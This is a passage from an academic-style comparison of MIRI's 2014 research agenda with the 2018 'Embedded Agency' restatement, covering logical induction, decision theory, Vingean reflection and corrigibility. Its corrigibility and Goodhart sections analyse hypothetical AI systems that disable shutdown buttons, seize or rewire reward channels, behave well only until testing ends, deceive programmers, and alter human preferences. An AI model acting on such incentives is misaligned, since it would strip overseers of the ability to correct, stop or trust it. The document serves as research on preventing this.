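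Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable method can satisfy the weaker criterion. Roughly, each day the method combines a growing number of traders into a single large trader, then finds prices at which that trader would not buy or sell anything.

Self-reference could have prevented this. For example, χ could be the sentence "my price is below 50 cents". Everyone should buy χ when its price is below 50 cents, because χ is then true, and sell it at any other price, because χ is then false. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore required traders to respond continuously to prices, so that a tiny change in price changes an order only slightly. A trader that buys at one price and sells at a higher one must then do neither at some price in between, and the market can settle there.

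If a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, a logical inductor (a reasoner that meets the criterion) will eventually recognize the pattern, even if no general proof of it exists. From then on, it will be confident by day *n* that the *n*th output is 0, 1 or 2, even if running the program on that input would take vastly longer. Otherwise, a trader could keep buying the underpriced shares and wait for each output to be proved. Similarly, if late digits of π are hard to predict, the inductor will give "the *n*th digit is a 7" a probability of about 10%.

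### Which questions it answered

Logical induction gives a substantial answer to the problem of impossible possibilities. Its prices converge to a consistent probability distribution over all completions of the theory. The "worlds" in its definition also closely resemble the possibilities that Soares and Fallenstein suggested, since they may contain contradictions that nobody has found yet.

As the paper acknowledged, an algorithm that Demski published in 2012 was already consistent in the limit. But such an algorithm could hold absurd beliefs about a calculation until the calculation finished. Logical inductors improved on this by reaching reasonable beliefs early. Even so, there is no computable limit on how long their beliefs take to converge, and the paper's algorithm is far too slow to use.

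The result partly answered the question about logical priors and partly changed it. Garrabrant and colleagues listed 17 properties that earlier writers had wanted, and proved that their method has 12 of them. For example, in the limit it gives nonzero probability to every consistent theory whose axioms a computer could list. They also showed that no computable method can both become fully consistent in the limit and grow certain of every true general claim as it checks more instances. These findings helped settle which properties are possible.

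But a logical inductor does not start with a prior and update it by Bayes' rule whenever a proof arrives. Demski and Garrabrant explained why that plan fails. No computable probability distribution is consistent with a rich enough mathematical theory, so a limited reasoner would have to start with an inconsistent one. As the reasoner conditioned on more proved facts, its beliefs would swing wildly instead of settling. By 2018, a good logical prior seemed to be the wrong goal.

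"Logical Induction" left more questions open about decision-making. Its method doesn't determine which questions to think about or how much effort to spend on each. It was also unclear how well the method would handle "counterpossible" questions, such as what would follow if a proved theorem were false. This is the problem of logical counterfactuals again, and Garrabrant and colleagues cited Soares and Fallenstein when they raised it. The agenda had said that a theory of logical uncertainty seemed necessary for a satisfactory theory of counterfactuals. There was now a theory of logical uncertainty, at least for reasoners with a great deal of time, but it did not yield a theory of counterfactuals.

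The paper called logical induction a "partial solution", as did *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation of the criterion. For the five-and-ten problem, Demski and Garrabrant cite Fallenstein's note and Garrabrant's 2017 post "Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory". The post's title suggests that the problem remained after logical induction, which may be partly why they gave the problem such prominence.

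### Acting as one would have promised to act

The 2014 agenda already included updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, as a promising approach. Under UDT, an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its program wherever that program runs, which leads it to cooperate with its copy. It should also choose a whole policy, a rule for what to do after each possible observation, and then stick to it.

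*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* explains the second idea with a blackmail story. A researcher who can predict an agent perfectly has a computer virus that would cost each of them at least $150 million. The researcher will release the virus only if sure that the agent will then pay $100 million to stop it. Once the virus is out, a causal decision theorist pays, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. An agent with a policy of refusing loses nothing, because the researcher never releases the virus.

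Soares and Fallenstein argued that an agent would not reliably fix this weakness by rewriting itself. Suppose the researcher has already copied the agent's original source code and will base the prediction on that copy. A causal decision theorist believes it cannot influence what the copy does, so it sees no reason to commit to refusing.

Demski and Garrabrant make the point with a game that involves no threats. Alice receives a card that is High or Low with equal probability, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability *p* that the card is High. Alice loses *p*² dollars whichever card she has. Bob loses *p*² dollars if the card is Low and (1 − *p*)² if it is High, so he does best by stating what he believes. If he thinks the odds are even, saying ½ costs him 25 cents, while saying 0 or 1 would cost him 50 cents on average.

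Suppose Alice sees a Low card. If she shows it, Bob says 0 and she loses nothing. If she hides it, she may lose 25 cents. But Bob is good at reasoning about Alice, so if she is someone who shows Low cards, he can infer that a hidden card is High.

| Alice's policy | Loss with Low card | Loss with High card | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show Low, hide High | $0 | $1 | 50¢ |
| Never show | 25¢ | 25¢ | 25¢ |

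Before the deal, Alice would want to commit to never showing the card. Under UDT, she follows that policy even after she sees a Low card, and even if she plays only once.

To choose this policy, she has to give weight to the High card she did not receive. That is straightforward when the card could have been different. But suppose a digit of π decides the card, and Alice calculates that the digit makes it Low. She now knows that a High card is mathematically impossible. To give it weight, she would have to act on the probabilities she had before the calculation, and it is unclear how far back she should go. Demski and Garrabrant use the term *logical updatelessness* for the general problem of combining UDT, which assumes a Bayesian reasoner, with logical uncertainty, which does not fit the Bayesian pattern.

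On each earlier day, a logical inductor does have a probability for the digit. However, UDT also relies on the earlier self to foresee every situation, which a limited agent cannot do. Even if it could, the earlier self would have far too many policies to compare, a larger calculation than the later self faces, and it is less capable than the later self. With two actions and 20 possible observations, there are 2<sup>20</sup> policies, more than a million.

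### Realizability and other players

The demand that the earlier self foresee everything is a form of realizability, the assumption that the truth is among the hypotheses under consideration. Without realizability, a Bayesian reasoner's predictions are still guaranteed not to be much worse than those of its best hypothesis, but it can lose many other guarantees.

Suppose a coin is fair, but a reasoner considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 60% of the time or 40%. Each head multiplies the odds for the first hypothesis by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. The reasoner is about 98% sure of the first hypothesis whenever heads are ten ahead, and equally sure of the second whenever tails are ten ahead. A fair coin keeps producing leads of both kinds, so the reasoner's opinion never settles. Demski and Garrabrant list such oscillation, badly calibrated probabilities and mistaken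 conclusions about causes as possible consequences of leaving out the true hypothesis. They add that the known results on how well AIXI acts, as opposed to predicts, all assume realizability, meaning that the true hypothesis is among those considered.

In a game, the assumption can even contradict itself. Suppose two people play rock-paper-scissors, each can predict the other perfectly, and each chooses the winning reply. If one plays rock, the other plays paper, but then the first should have played scissors. No pair of moves is consistent with both predictions. If each player instead simulates the other, the simulations go on forever. Game theorists avoid the contradiction by having both players choose each move with probability one third. Neither player can then do better, but this does not explain how players who start out ignorant of each other could learn to play this way.

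Such players would need prior beliefs that give some probability to each other's actual strategy, a condition known as a *grain of truth*. AIXI does not meet this condition when it plays against another AIXI, because its prior includes only computable environments and its opponent is not computable.

Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano gave a general solution in 2015, and Taylor and Fallenstein developed it further with Jan Leike in 2016. It relies on a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about what computer programs will do, including programs that consult the same oracle. For example, a program might ask the oracle whether its own output is more likely than not to be 1, then do the opposite of what the answer implies. An oracle that always gave the same answer would be wrong. The reflective oracle instead answers "yes" or "no" at random with equal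 probability, so the program outputs 1 exactly half the time and neither answer is false. Players who use such an oracle can reason about one another as they would about anything else in their environment.

The oracle's coin toss serves the same purpose as continuous trading in logical induction, where the price of χ can settle near 50 cents. Agents with a reflective oracle can make decisions in a world that contains other agents as powerful as themselves, but they need unlimited computing power and know everything that follows from their beliefs. Logical inductors do not need to know all the consequences of their beliefs, but they do not make decisions.

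### Framing or theorems?

MIRI's progress ratings suggest that the new results came mostly in logical uncertainty and naturalized induction. MIRI rated these two areas together at 5, 5 and 2 out of 5 for 2015, 2016 and 2017, and rated decision theory at 3 each year, as predicted. Although these are self-assessments, they match the published record, which includes reflective oracles in 2015 and logical induction in 2016.

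They also match the differences between the two documents. Progress in decision theory was modest, and the problems of 2014 remained in 2018 in much the same form. The new framing partly explains the choice of the five-and-ten problem as the leading example, because the example needs only an agent that is part of its world. The choice did not depend on any theorem later than 2013. The emphasis on the agent's own point of view also comes from the framing. Logical updatelessness is the main addition, and builds on UDT and the research on logical uncertainty.

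The list of problems in logical uncertainty changed mainly because of new theorems. "Impossible possibilities" and "logical priors" were sensible names for what researchers lacked in 2014. Logical induction then gave a theoretical answer to the problem of impossible possibilities, and logical priors no longer seemed to be the right question. The remaining work was to make such reasoning practical and connect it with decisions, which one general entry could cover. Logical uncertainty also lost its separate heading, but that matters less, because the agenda already described reasoning about a world that contains the reasoner as inherently a problem of logical uncertainty, and MIRI's older scoring scheme already gave the subject a joint score with naturalized induction.

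The repackaging view is therefore close to right about decision theory but misleading about logical uncertainty. Even so, the changes in logical uncertainty do not show that MIRI had given the research a new purpose. Some of the differences between 2014 and 2018 reflect progress, as expected after four years of work on open problems.

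## Robust delegation: three 2014 topics under one name

In 2018, Demski and Garrabrant combined three of the agenda's topics under the heading "robust delegation". They claimed that an agent that has to trust its own future self is in basically the same position as a person who has to trust a machine. New theorems had little to do with the merger.

### Three topics with different purposes

The 2014 agenda placed Vingean reflection under reliable agent design. Soares and Fallenstein thought that people would probably not build a superintelligent system directly. They would build a less capable system that then created a superintelligent one or turned itself into one, and the result would depend on how well the original system reasoned about its successor. Existing methods could verify that a military drone obeys its rules of engagement, but an AI general running a whole war would be much harder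 to check because it would come up with strategies nobody had expected.

A reasoner cannot judge a smarter successor by working out its every move. If it could, the successor would not be smarter. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Vingean principle, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. The reasoner therefore needs more abstract grounds for trusting the successor. Arbital's *Vingean reflection*, an article on a reference site about AI alignment, uses the chess computer Deep Blue as an example. People could not predict its exact moves, but they knew how it searched the game tree, so they had good reason to believe its moves were aimed at winning.

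Corrigibility came under error tolerance in the 2014 agenda. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls a system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, even though rational agents have incentives to resist. In the agenda, Soares and Fallenstein asked what sort of reasoning reflects the fact that the reasoner is incomplete and may have dangerous flaws. They doubted that penalties for deception would work, because an agent could mislead people in ways the penalty's definition of deception did not cover. Learning values by observing people would not make a system safe either, since it could still resist changes to a faulty learning method.

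Value learning was the main subject of the third heading. Programs can learn from examples to recognize cats in pictures, though nobody can write down a rule for doing so, and Soares and Fallenstein hoped that a system could learn values in a similar way. But if people label scenes of happy humans "good" and scenes of suffering "bad", the simplest rule that fits may be that people value human-shaped things that look happy. The system might then build many smiling animatronic figures. To prevent this, it would have to notice which questions its examples don't settle and ask its operators about them.

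In each topic, a maker has to rely on something that may surpass it. The maker was a machine in Vingean reflection and a group of people in corrigibility and value learning.

### The Löbian obstacle

Researchers studied Vingean reflection mainly through agents that act on formal proofs. In the abstract of their supporting report, which MIRI released in January 2015, Fallenstein and Soares conceded that real agents were unlikely to rely on proofs alone, but they considered proofs the best available model of abstract reasoning. The usual model of a rational agent, which maximizes expected utility, does not satisfy the Vingean principle. Such an agent knows everything that follows from its beliefs, so it could work out its successor's actions in advance.

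Suppose an agent takes an action only after proving, in a proof system *T*, that the action is safe. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule and also uses *T*.

1. The agent can read the successor's program, so it can prove that the successor will take an action only if *T* proves that action safe.
2. Before it builds the successor, it has to prove that whatever the successor does will actually be safe.
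3. It therefore needs to get from "*T* proves that this action is safe" to "this action is safe". With *S* for "this action is safe" and □ for "*T* proves", it needs □*S* → *S*.
4. By Löb's theorem, which also produces the spurious proofs in the five-and-ten problem, *T* can prove □*S* → *S* only if it can prove *S* itself.
5. To trust the successor with every action open to it, the agent would have to be able to prove every one of those actions safe, including the dangerous ones.

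An agent with a reliable proof system cannot prove that the system is reliable, so it cannot approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does. Soares and Fallenstein called this the Löbian obstacle.

Adding an axiom that *T* is reliable creates a stronger system, *T*+1. An agent that uses *T*+1 can approve a successor that uses *T*, but not one that uses *T*+1. An agent that starts with 100 such axioms can therefore have a line of at most 100 successors. Each can prove less than its maker, whereas self-improvement should make each successor more capable.

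Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found some technical ways around the obstacle. In one, the number of generations left is an unknown quantity, *k*. The agent trusts its successor's proofs if *k* > 0, but it can never prove that *k* > 0. Someone outside the system can see that *k* could be arbitrarily large, so the line of successors need not end. But it is unclear what *k* would mean to an agent that reasoned this way.

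### The procrastination paradox

A simpler solution would be for each agent to assume that the next agent's proof system is reliable, without assuming this about its own. The online post *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* describes how this can go wrong. In its example, there is a different agent for each day and no last day. Each agent wants someone to press a button, either on that agent's day or on any later day.

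1. Today's agent knows that tomorrow's agent will act only on a proof that someone will press the button, then or later.
2. It trusts that proof, so it concludes that someone will press the button even if it does nothing today.
3. It leaves the button alone.
4. Every later agent reasons in the same way, and nobody ever presses the button.

These agents are all consistent, but they all believe something false. Agents that trust their future selves because they trust their own reasoning are inconsistent. Agents that trust their future selves for no reason tend to be consistent but unsound, meaning they can prove false statements. According to Demski and Garrabrant, a successful theory has to avoid both problems.

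The post shows that the paradox remains even with reflective oracles, the imaginary devices that let equally powerful agents reason about each other. Suppose an agent has to press the button only if the oracle gives a probability below 1 that someone will press it later. If the oracle always gives a probability of 1, nobody has to press it. The oracle's answers are still consistent, because each depends on what happens the next day and there is no last day on which the mistake would show.

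Some commenters found it hard to take the paradox seriously. If there were a last day, that day's agent would have nobody to rely on and would press the button. Rewards that shrink with time would also give today's agent a reason to act. If the reward for pressing the button halves every day, pressing today earns 1 and waiting earns at most ½. One reply was that people immediately see that they should press the button even when there is no last day, so a theory that gets this wrong has missed something about how people reason.

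*Vingean Reflection*, a list of open problems from a MIRI summer workshop, reported that existing methods could solve both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox but were "by no means satisfactory". Their success on the standard examples made it harder to see what was wrong with them. Demski and Garrabrant added that the results covered only limited types of agent, such as satisficers, which accept any outcome that is good enough.

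### The shutdown problem and utility indifference

The main example in corrigibility research was older than the agenda. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of betrayal. A very intelligent AI could first take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent, so that it would have no reason to interfere.

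Soares and colleagues studied a milder version with a shutdown button. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2014), they wanted an agent that shuts down safely when someone presses the button, has no incentive to prevent or cause the press, and passes this behaviour on to any subsystem it creates or new version of itself. No proposal had met all these requirements.

Utility indifference works by compensation. Suppose an agent expects 10 points from carrying on with its work and 2 from shutting down. It would have good reason to disable the button. Its designers can remove the reason by adding 8 points if someone presses the button, so that the agent expects 10 either way. More generally, let *U*<sub>N</sub> be its score for normal work, *U*<sub>S</sub> its score for shutting down and *a* the action it takes before anyone decides whether to press the button. Its total score is

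$$U = \begin{cases} U_N & \text{if nobody presses} \\ U_S + E[U_N \mid \text{no press}, a] - E[U_S \mid \text{press}, a] & \text{if someone presses} \end{cases}$$

where *E* stands for the expected value. On average, the *U*<sub>S</sub> terms cancel in the second line, so the agent expects the same score whether or not anyone presses the button. It therefore chooses *a* as if nobody ever will.

This also gives the agent no reason to keep the button useful. Suppose the agent is building a helper and would save 0.1 points by leaving out the helper's off switch. The helper would then keep working after a shutdown, which lowers the shutdown score from 2 to 0.

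| | Nobody presses | Someone presses |
|---|---|---|
| **Helper has an off switch** | 10 | 2 + 8 = 10 |
| **Helper has no off switch** | 10.1 | 0 + 10.1 = 10.1 |

The compensation grows to cover the damage, so the agent leaves the switch out. A variant that always counts both scores would correct this, since the agent would then score 10 + 2 = 12 points with the switch and 10.1 without it. However, the designers would have to decide how much normal work a safe shutdown is worth.

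The formula also mistakenly treats an unpressed button as evidence. Suppose the agent's work will earn 20 points if demand is high and nothing if it is low. If both are equally likely, the agent's expected score is 10. The agent could arrange for someone to press the button whenever demand is low. An unpressed button would then mean that demand was high, which raises the agent's expected score to 20. This gives the agent a reason to cause shutdowns. The usual fix is to calculate what would happen if an outside force kept anyone from pressing the button, instead of inferring demand from the fact that no one pressed it.

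Demski and Garrabrant listed corrigibility as an open problem and cited the 2015 paper, but their chapter on robust delegation has no section on it and does not discuss the shutdown problem or utility indifference. In 2018 they also replaced the 2014 question of how an agent should reason about its own flaws with the question of how an initial agent can get its successor to allow changes, or even help with them.

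### The argument for merging

In the 2018 chapter, an agent that builds a more capable successor has to judge something more intelligent than itself. The successor, in turn, has to respect the goals of a maker it can see is inconsistent, in situations the maker could not understand.

Demski and Garrabrant illustrated the successor's side with an adult trying to help a toddler. The toddler may be too irrational to have clear goals, or may want things that make sense only given mistaken beliefs about the world. The adult may be able to make the toddler seem to want almost anything by asking questions in the right way. The agenda had described value learning mostly from the designers' side, as giving a system the right training data and a good model of its operators. The toddler example makes it clearer that a system could be willing to help and still not know what helping would mean.

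The enlarged text describes three forms of the problem: a person building an AI system, an agent trusting its own future selves, and an AI system building a more intelligent successor. Demski and Garrabrant argue that treating these as different problems is "itself a dualistic view", because an embedded agent's future self is another part of its environment. For example, an AI system might rewrite its own program, or it might start the new program on a second computer and delete itself. Both leave the world in much the same state, although people would say that the system changed in the first case and was replaced in the second.

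Garrabrant added a "last minute emphasis" in a comment under Demski and Garrabrant's *Robust Delegation* (2018), the instalment posted on 4 November. Garrabrant conceded that choosing a successor seems less fundamental to agency than making decisions or having a model of the world, but argued that it seems more fundamental if one thinks of an agent that has to keep pursuing its goals as it changes. Bensinger replied that Demski had added a note about this to the text.

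Part of this argument dates from 2014, when Soares and Fallenstein wrote that a system might create a superintelligent one "either anew or via self-modification" and treated both cases as Vingean reflection. The new part was to include people among the creators.

### Goodhart's law

Much of the chapter is about Goodhart's law, which the agenda did not name. The law concerns the different ways a proxy, a measure that stands in for what people want, can fail. Demski and Garrabrant took four versions of it from a 2018 paper by David Manheim and Garrabrant.

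| Version | Why the proxy fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The proxy matches the goal only imperfectly, so the best scores are partly luck | A coach picks basketball players by height alone |
| Causal | The proxy and the goal go together, but raising one does not raise the other | Someone carries an umbrella to make it rain |
| Extremal | Strong optimization leads to unusual cases where the two no longer go together | A system that has learned to value happy faces builds smiling machines |
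| Adversarial | Another agent manipulates the proxy | A program behaves well until testing is over |

The smiling machines come from the 2014 agenda, where Soares and Fallenstein used them to illustrate gaps in training data. Demski and Garrabrant thought the four versions tend to appear in the order of the table as optimization gets stronger, so a system that has overcome one may still fail on the next.

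They gave a numerical example of the regressional version. Suppose players' true ability follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so nearly everyone is between −3 and 3. A faulty test adds or subtracts 10 points with equal probability. Ann scores 10.5 and Ben scores −8. A coach who relies on the raw scores will choose Ann and expect her ability to be 10.5.

But Ann's true ability must be either 0.5 or 20.5, and 20.5 is practically impossible. Ben's must be either 2 or −18, so it is almost certainly 2. A coach who uses Bayes' rule to combine the scores with what is known about players in general will choose Ben and not be disappointed. The raw scores are unbiased, since the errors average out to zero for each player, but they mislead a coach who relies on them alone because the highest scores belong mostly to players whose errors were positive.

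Bayes' rule can rarely remove so much of the error. Often it only lowers the coach's expectations without helping the coach find a better player. The calculation may also be too difficult, and it relies on realizability, which here means that the coach has considered how the test actually goes wrong. This assumption matters more in the extremal version, where a strong optimizer looks for the cases that nobody considered.

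Manheim commented under *Robust Delegation* that the adversarial version involves the same three failures as the others and is not a separate kind. Manheim thought other agents mainly add problems of coordination and competition for resources, which can make the failures much worse. Demski and Garrabrant had reason to keep the category, because a search through a large enough set of possible designs may find one that manipulates the search, even if there was no enemy at the start.

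### Stable pointers to value

People need proxies because they cannot state their goals exactly. Demski and Garrabrant therefore asked whether a successor could use its greater intelligence to work out what its maker wants. AIXI learns what to do from rewards, which its programmers might give by pressing a button whenever they like what it does. But taking control of the button, known as wireheading, earns AIXI more reward than pleasing the programmers.

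MIRI's *Robust Delegation*, the blog version of the chapter, considers moving the button into the agent as a sealed box that works out what reward people would want to give. The box could even penalize tampering, but an agent that wants high output from it would still have a reason to take it over. Demski and Garrabrant credit Daniel Dewey with a way to avoid this. In 2011 he described observation-utility maximizers, which use the box as it is now to judge the expected results of each plan.

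| Plan | Reward the box would later pay | Score the present box gives the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Do useful work | 8 | 8 |
| Rewire the box | 100 | 0 |

A reward maximizer compares the numbers in the middle column and rewires the box, while an observation-utility maximizer compares those in the last column and does useful work. The observation-utility maximizer can predict that a rewired box would output 100, but it evaluates plans with the present box, which assigns no value to that output.

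This solves wireheading only if the box already measures the right thing. The designers could let the agent learn what to value, starting from a range of possible goals that they specify. The agent would then need to identify humans correctly, since a mistake could lead back to wireheading. Even if it did, changing people might be easier than satisfying them. Demski and Garrabrant imagined a drug that makes people care only about taking more of it. An agent that wants to satisfy human preferences could have a reason to hand out this drug.

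"Embedded Agency" concludes that an agent tends to tamper with whatever its designers mark as the source of value, whether this is a button, a box or a person. A "stable pointer" would refer to someone's values without giving the agent a reason to alter them. One promising idea came from Tom Everitt and colleagues, who compared ways of arranging feedback in 2017. If the only evidence about a situation's value comes from that situation, corruption can make it look excellent, but evidence from other situations gives the agent a chance to discover the corruption.

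Soares and Fallenstein had seen much of this danger when they objected to AIXI-like agents, adding that punishing such an agent for trying to seize the reward channel would only teach it to deceive its programmers until it was strong enough to succeed. However, they discussed this under world-models, separately from value learning. The 2018 chapter covers the two subjects together, which makes it easier to see that the channel an agent seizes can be a human.

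### Would one solution work for both?

A theory of trust in one's future self would not also tell people how to trust a machine, which limits how far the merger goes beyond a new grouping. Suppose someone overcame the Löbian obstacle with a proof system that lets an agent approve successors that reason as it does. An AI system whose goal is to make diamonds could then build a thousand generations of successors, copying its goal into each one. People could not use the method this way, because they cannot read their goals from their brains and copy them into a machine. If they guessed their goals wrongly, the successors would reliably inherit the mistake.

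Demski and Garrabrant came close to conceding this when they wrote that someone building another agent faces the problem of giving it the right values "more directly" than someone relying on a future self. That is hard to reconcile with their claim that there is no deep difference between the two cases.

People may also be able to avoid the Löbian obstacle in ways that a fully self-improving agent cannot. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes that self-modifying programs should have to supply proofs with their modifications. As long as the proof checker never changes, such a program does not need to approve a new one. A commenter on *Seeking collaborators*, a post about continuing research on tiling agents, likewise preferred research that assumes a "fixed meta level", a part of the learning method that stays the same. The commenter still thought the obstacle was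 important for systems that improve themselves all the way to superintelligence.

Of the three topics, corrigibility fits least well under robust delegation. Research on Vingean reflection aims at successors that keep their makers' goals, while a corrigible system has to let people change its goals. Soares and Fallenstein had identified an agent's incentive to preserve its own preferences as what makes corrigibility difficult. Correction also requires two parties. People who build a machine are still there to correct it, but an agent that rewrites itself no longer exists in its old form and cannot object to the result, unless it keeps a copy of its earlier self running.

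The best argument on the other side is that an AI system, like a person, may not fully understand its own goals, as Demski and Garrabrant pointed out. The diamond maker has an explicit goal, but a system that learned its goals from examples might have no statement of them to copy. To build a successor with a very different design, it would have to solve value learning much as people do. Even the diamond maker could have trouble passing on its goal if its successor used a different theory of matter.

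The topics also depend on one another. A shutdown button is of little use if the machine can build a successor without one, so Soares and colleagues required the shutdown behaviour to spread to new systems. Arbital's *Utility indifference* links corrigibility to value learning by describing a switch between two goals as the most basic form of learning values from observation. Soares and Fallenstein had warned about leaving corrigibility research to a deceptive system, and in the retitled agenda they extended that warning to every AI problem.

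In 2018, Demski and Garrabrant applied the requirement about successors more widely. They objected to quantilizers, which choose at random among fairly good actions to avoid extreme ones, partly because a quantilizer has no special reason to build successors that also avoid extreme actions. To count as a solution, a safety method would therefore have to keep working after the system improves itself. This is a higher standard than the agenda set for most of its problems, so the merger changed some of the substance as well as the name.

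The repackaging view is therefore incomplete, but Demski and Garrabrant did not show that the three topics are one problem. The case for merging them is strongest for Vingean reflection and value learning, where the chapter identifies difficulties that could face both humans building an AI and an AI building its successor. The chapter adds little on corrigibility beyond a new definition.

### The missing operators

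The merger also made the people who build and operate the system less visible. In the 2014 agenda, programmers correct the system, and operators answer its questions and supply the preferences it is meant to learn. Soares and Fallenstein warned that total control over a superintelligent system would put unprecedented power in the hands of a few people. They wanted designers to consider agents that act in the interest of all humanity, or perhaps all sentient life, and not just carry out their operators' intentions. They raised these moral questions, though they largely set them aside.

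The 2018 restatement replaces the operators with an "initial agent" that has its own goals, and delegation succeeds if the successor serves those goals. The initial agent could be a doctor, a dictator or a machine. This generality is useful for a theory of agents, and it let Demski and Garrabrant compare the problem with royal succession and with keeping an organization true to its purpose. But the description leaves out everyone who is affected by the successor and had no part in making it.

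People still appear in the chapter's examples, where they press reward buttons and take a drug that changes their preferences. Demski's 2020 additions made the link to AI alignment explicit but did not restore the shutdown button example, which readers can find only by following the citation to the 2015 paper.

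## Problems left out in 2018, and the 2016 agenda that took them up

Five of the fifteen problems in the 2014 agenda have no separate entry in the 2018 restatement. Utility indifference is the easiest omission to explain, because it was a proposed way to achieve corrigibility, which Demski and Garrabrant kept. The other four are domesticity, ambiguity identification, operator modeling and normative uncertainty. In 2016 MIRI took up domesticity and ambiguity identification in a new agenda on machine learning, but that work soon stalled.

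### Low impact

In the 2014 agenda, a "domestic" system is one that would have a reason to change the world as little as possible while doing its job, so mistakes in its goals would do less damage. Soares and Fallenstein used three questions to show how hard such a system is to specify.

One problem was how to forbid a system from affecting the physical world when its memory is physical. Every calculation changes the memory, so a system that took the rule literally could not think. Another was how to restrict a system to its own hardware without letting it use its motherboard as a makeshift radio, as the genetic algorithm in Bird and Layzell's experiment had done. A third was how to rule out big changes when the system influences its programmers, who influence the world in chaotic ways.

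Suppose a programmer stays to read a long answer that a system printed, misses a train and meets a future business partner on the next one. A measure of impact that counted every later difference would rule out printing anything, while one that ignored all effects that pass through people would let the system manipulate them.

These difficulties arise because the system is part of its environment. Alexei, the video game player, could have a low impact on his game by pressing few buttons, and his thinking would not count as an effect. Domesticity would therefore have been a good example of the problems an embedded agent faces. However, the first arXiv version of "Embedded Agency" does not include domesticity in its introductory list of open problems or discuss it in the chapter on robust delegation, where corrigibility appears. The list of changes made in 2020 does not mention it either.

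### Learning values from people

The other three problems come from value learning. The smiling animatronic figures illustrate the first, ambiguity identification. Soares and Fallenstein wanted the system to ask its operators about new cases that differed from the old ones only in a respect the data had neglected. It would also need to ask about differences people care about, such as whether human-shaped things are really human, rather than ones they rarely care about, such as whether there is a breeze.

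To tell which gaps matter, a system needs a model of its operators. Soares and Fallenstein considered inverse reinforcement learning a good start. It assumes that a person is maximizing some reward and tries to infer that reward from the person's behaviour. But people are not perfect maximizers. Someone who plans to go to bed at eleven and then watches films until one did not necessarily want to stay up. A detailed model of the person's brain might predict both the plan and the late night without identifying which parts of the model were preferences. Operator modeling was the problem of finding a method that could still extract preferences as the model became more accurate.

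Normative uncertainty arises when the operators themselves don't know what the system should do. Soares and Fallenstein imagined people trying to build a system that does what they would want if they were better people. Nick Bostrom had suggested having the system work out what its operators would conclude with more information and more time to think. Soares and Fallenstein thought this would be difficult to formalize and left the problem largely to philosophers.

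Demski and Garrabrant did not entirely drop operator modeling. Their toddler example, already in the first arXiv version, raises much the same difficulty. They also discussed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine tries to help a person while working out what that person wants. The problem's name came later, in a mention that *Updates and additions to “Embedded Agency”* lists among the changes of August 2020.

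"Embedded Agency" kept less of ambiguity identification. Demski and Garrabrant suggested that an agent could represent its uncertainty about what to value and try to learn more, but their chapter on delegation does not explain how the agent would discover what its data leave open. They came closest to discussing normative uncertainty when they listed not knowing what we want among the main difficulties of giving a system values. That is a different problem, because people could know exactly what they want and still wonder whether they ought to want it.

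### The machine learning agenda

In July 2016 MIRI announced a second research agenda and said the team would spend about half its time on it from then on. Around March, Jessica Taylor had come to think that safety researchers should pay more attention to machine learning. Some colleagues had also begun to expect advanced AI sooner.

MIRI meant the new agenda to help most if advanced AI came relatively soon and developed fairly directly from existing methods. In the 2016 talk *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, Taylor said future general AI could plausibly share many qualities with the machine learning systems of the time. A commenter on *miri update and fundraising case* called this scenario relatively pessimistic, because it might leave little time for alignment research and the systems might rest on principles no clearer than those of deep learning at the time.

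*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, bases its eight research areas on two approaches, value specification and error tolerance, and credits both names to Soares and Fallenstein. It describes highly reliable agent design, the largest part of the 2014 agenda, as "a separate research program". Its opening example is a variant of an earlier one, with Parkinson's disease in place of cancer: a system looking for a cure damages the biosphere with its robotic laboratories.

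The table matches the eight areas to the 2014 problems, using MIRI's own comparisons where they exist. The last column gives the closest entry or passage in the first arXiv version of "Embedded Agency".

| 2016 research area | What the system should do | Related 2014 problem | Place in the 2018 restatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inductive ambiguity identification | Notice when its training data do not settle a case | Ambiguity identification | No entry |
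| Robust human imitation | Imitate people doing complex, difficult tasks | None | No entry |
| Informed oversight | Help an overseer judge its work | None | Listed under robust delegation |
| Generalizable environmental goals | Pursue goals about the world, not its sensor data | Ontology identification | Ontological crises |
| Conservative concepts | Exclude very unusual cases from what it learns | None | No entry |
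| Impact measures | Pursue its goals with few side effects | Domesticity | No entry |
| Mild optimization | Stop when the result is good enough | None | A short passage on quantilizers |
| Averting instrumental incentives | Have no default incentive to deceive people or compete for resources | Corrigibility | Corrigibility |

Ambiguity identification kept its name but moved closer to ordinary machine learning. Taylor and colleagues illustrated it with a well-known parable about a neural network that the US Army trained to tell American tanks from Soviet ones. In the training pictures, the Soviet tanks were all in sunshine and the American tanks all under cloud, so the network learned to recognize the weather. Taylor and colleagues added a similar story from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich, whose laboratory had a program that seemed very good at classifying insects on microscope slides.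 The program was using the size of the bubbles in the slides, which varied with the day each slide was made.

A picture of an American tank in sunshine would expose the network's mistake, because a rule based on the tank's shape classifies the picture as American and a rule based on brightness classifies it as Soviet. In active learning, a program keeps every rule that still seems plausible and asks a person to label examples on which the rules disagree. But most of these methods assume either that the possible rules are very simple or that future cases will resemble the training data. The Soviet army could violate the second assumption by disguising its tanks as American.

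Another method, conformal prediction, gives a set of possible labels that, under certain assumptions, contains the correct one about 95% of the time. Taylor and colleagues wanted a much stronger guarantee, for example that the system would make no significant mistakes after a certain period.

MIRI distinguished this approach from conservative concepts with the example of a cooking robot that finds too little food in the fridge. A robot that identifies ambiguities would notice it isn't sure whether cats are food and ask someone, while one with a conservative concept of food would assume they aren't.

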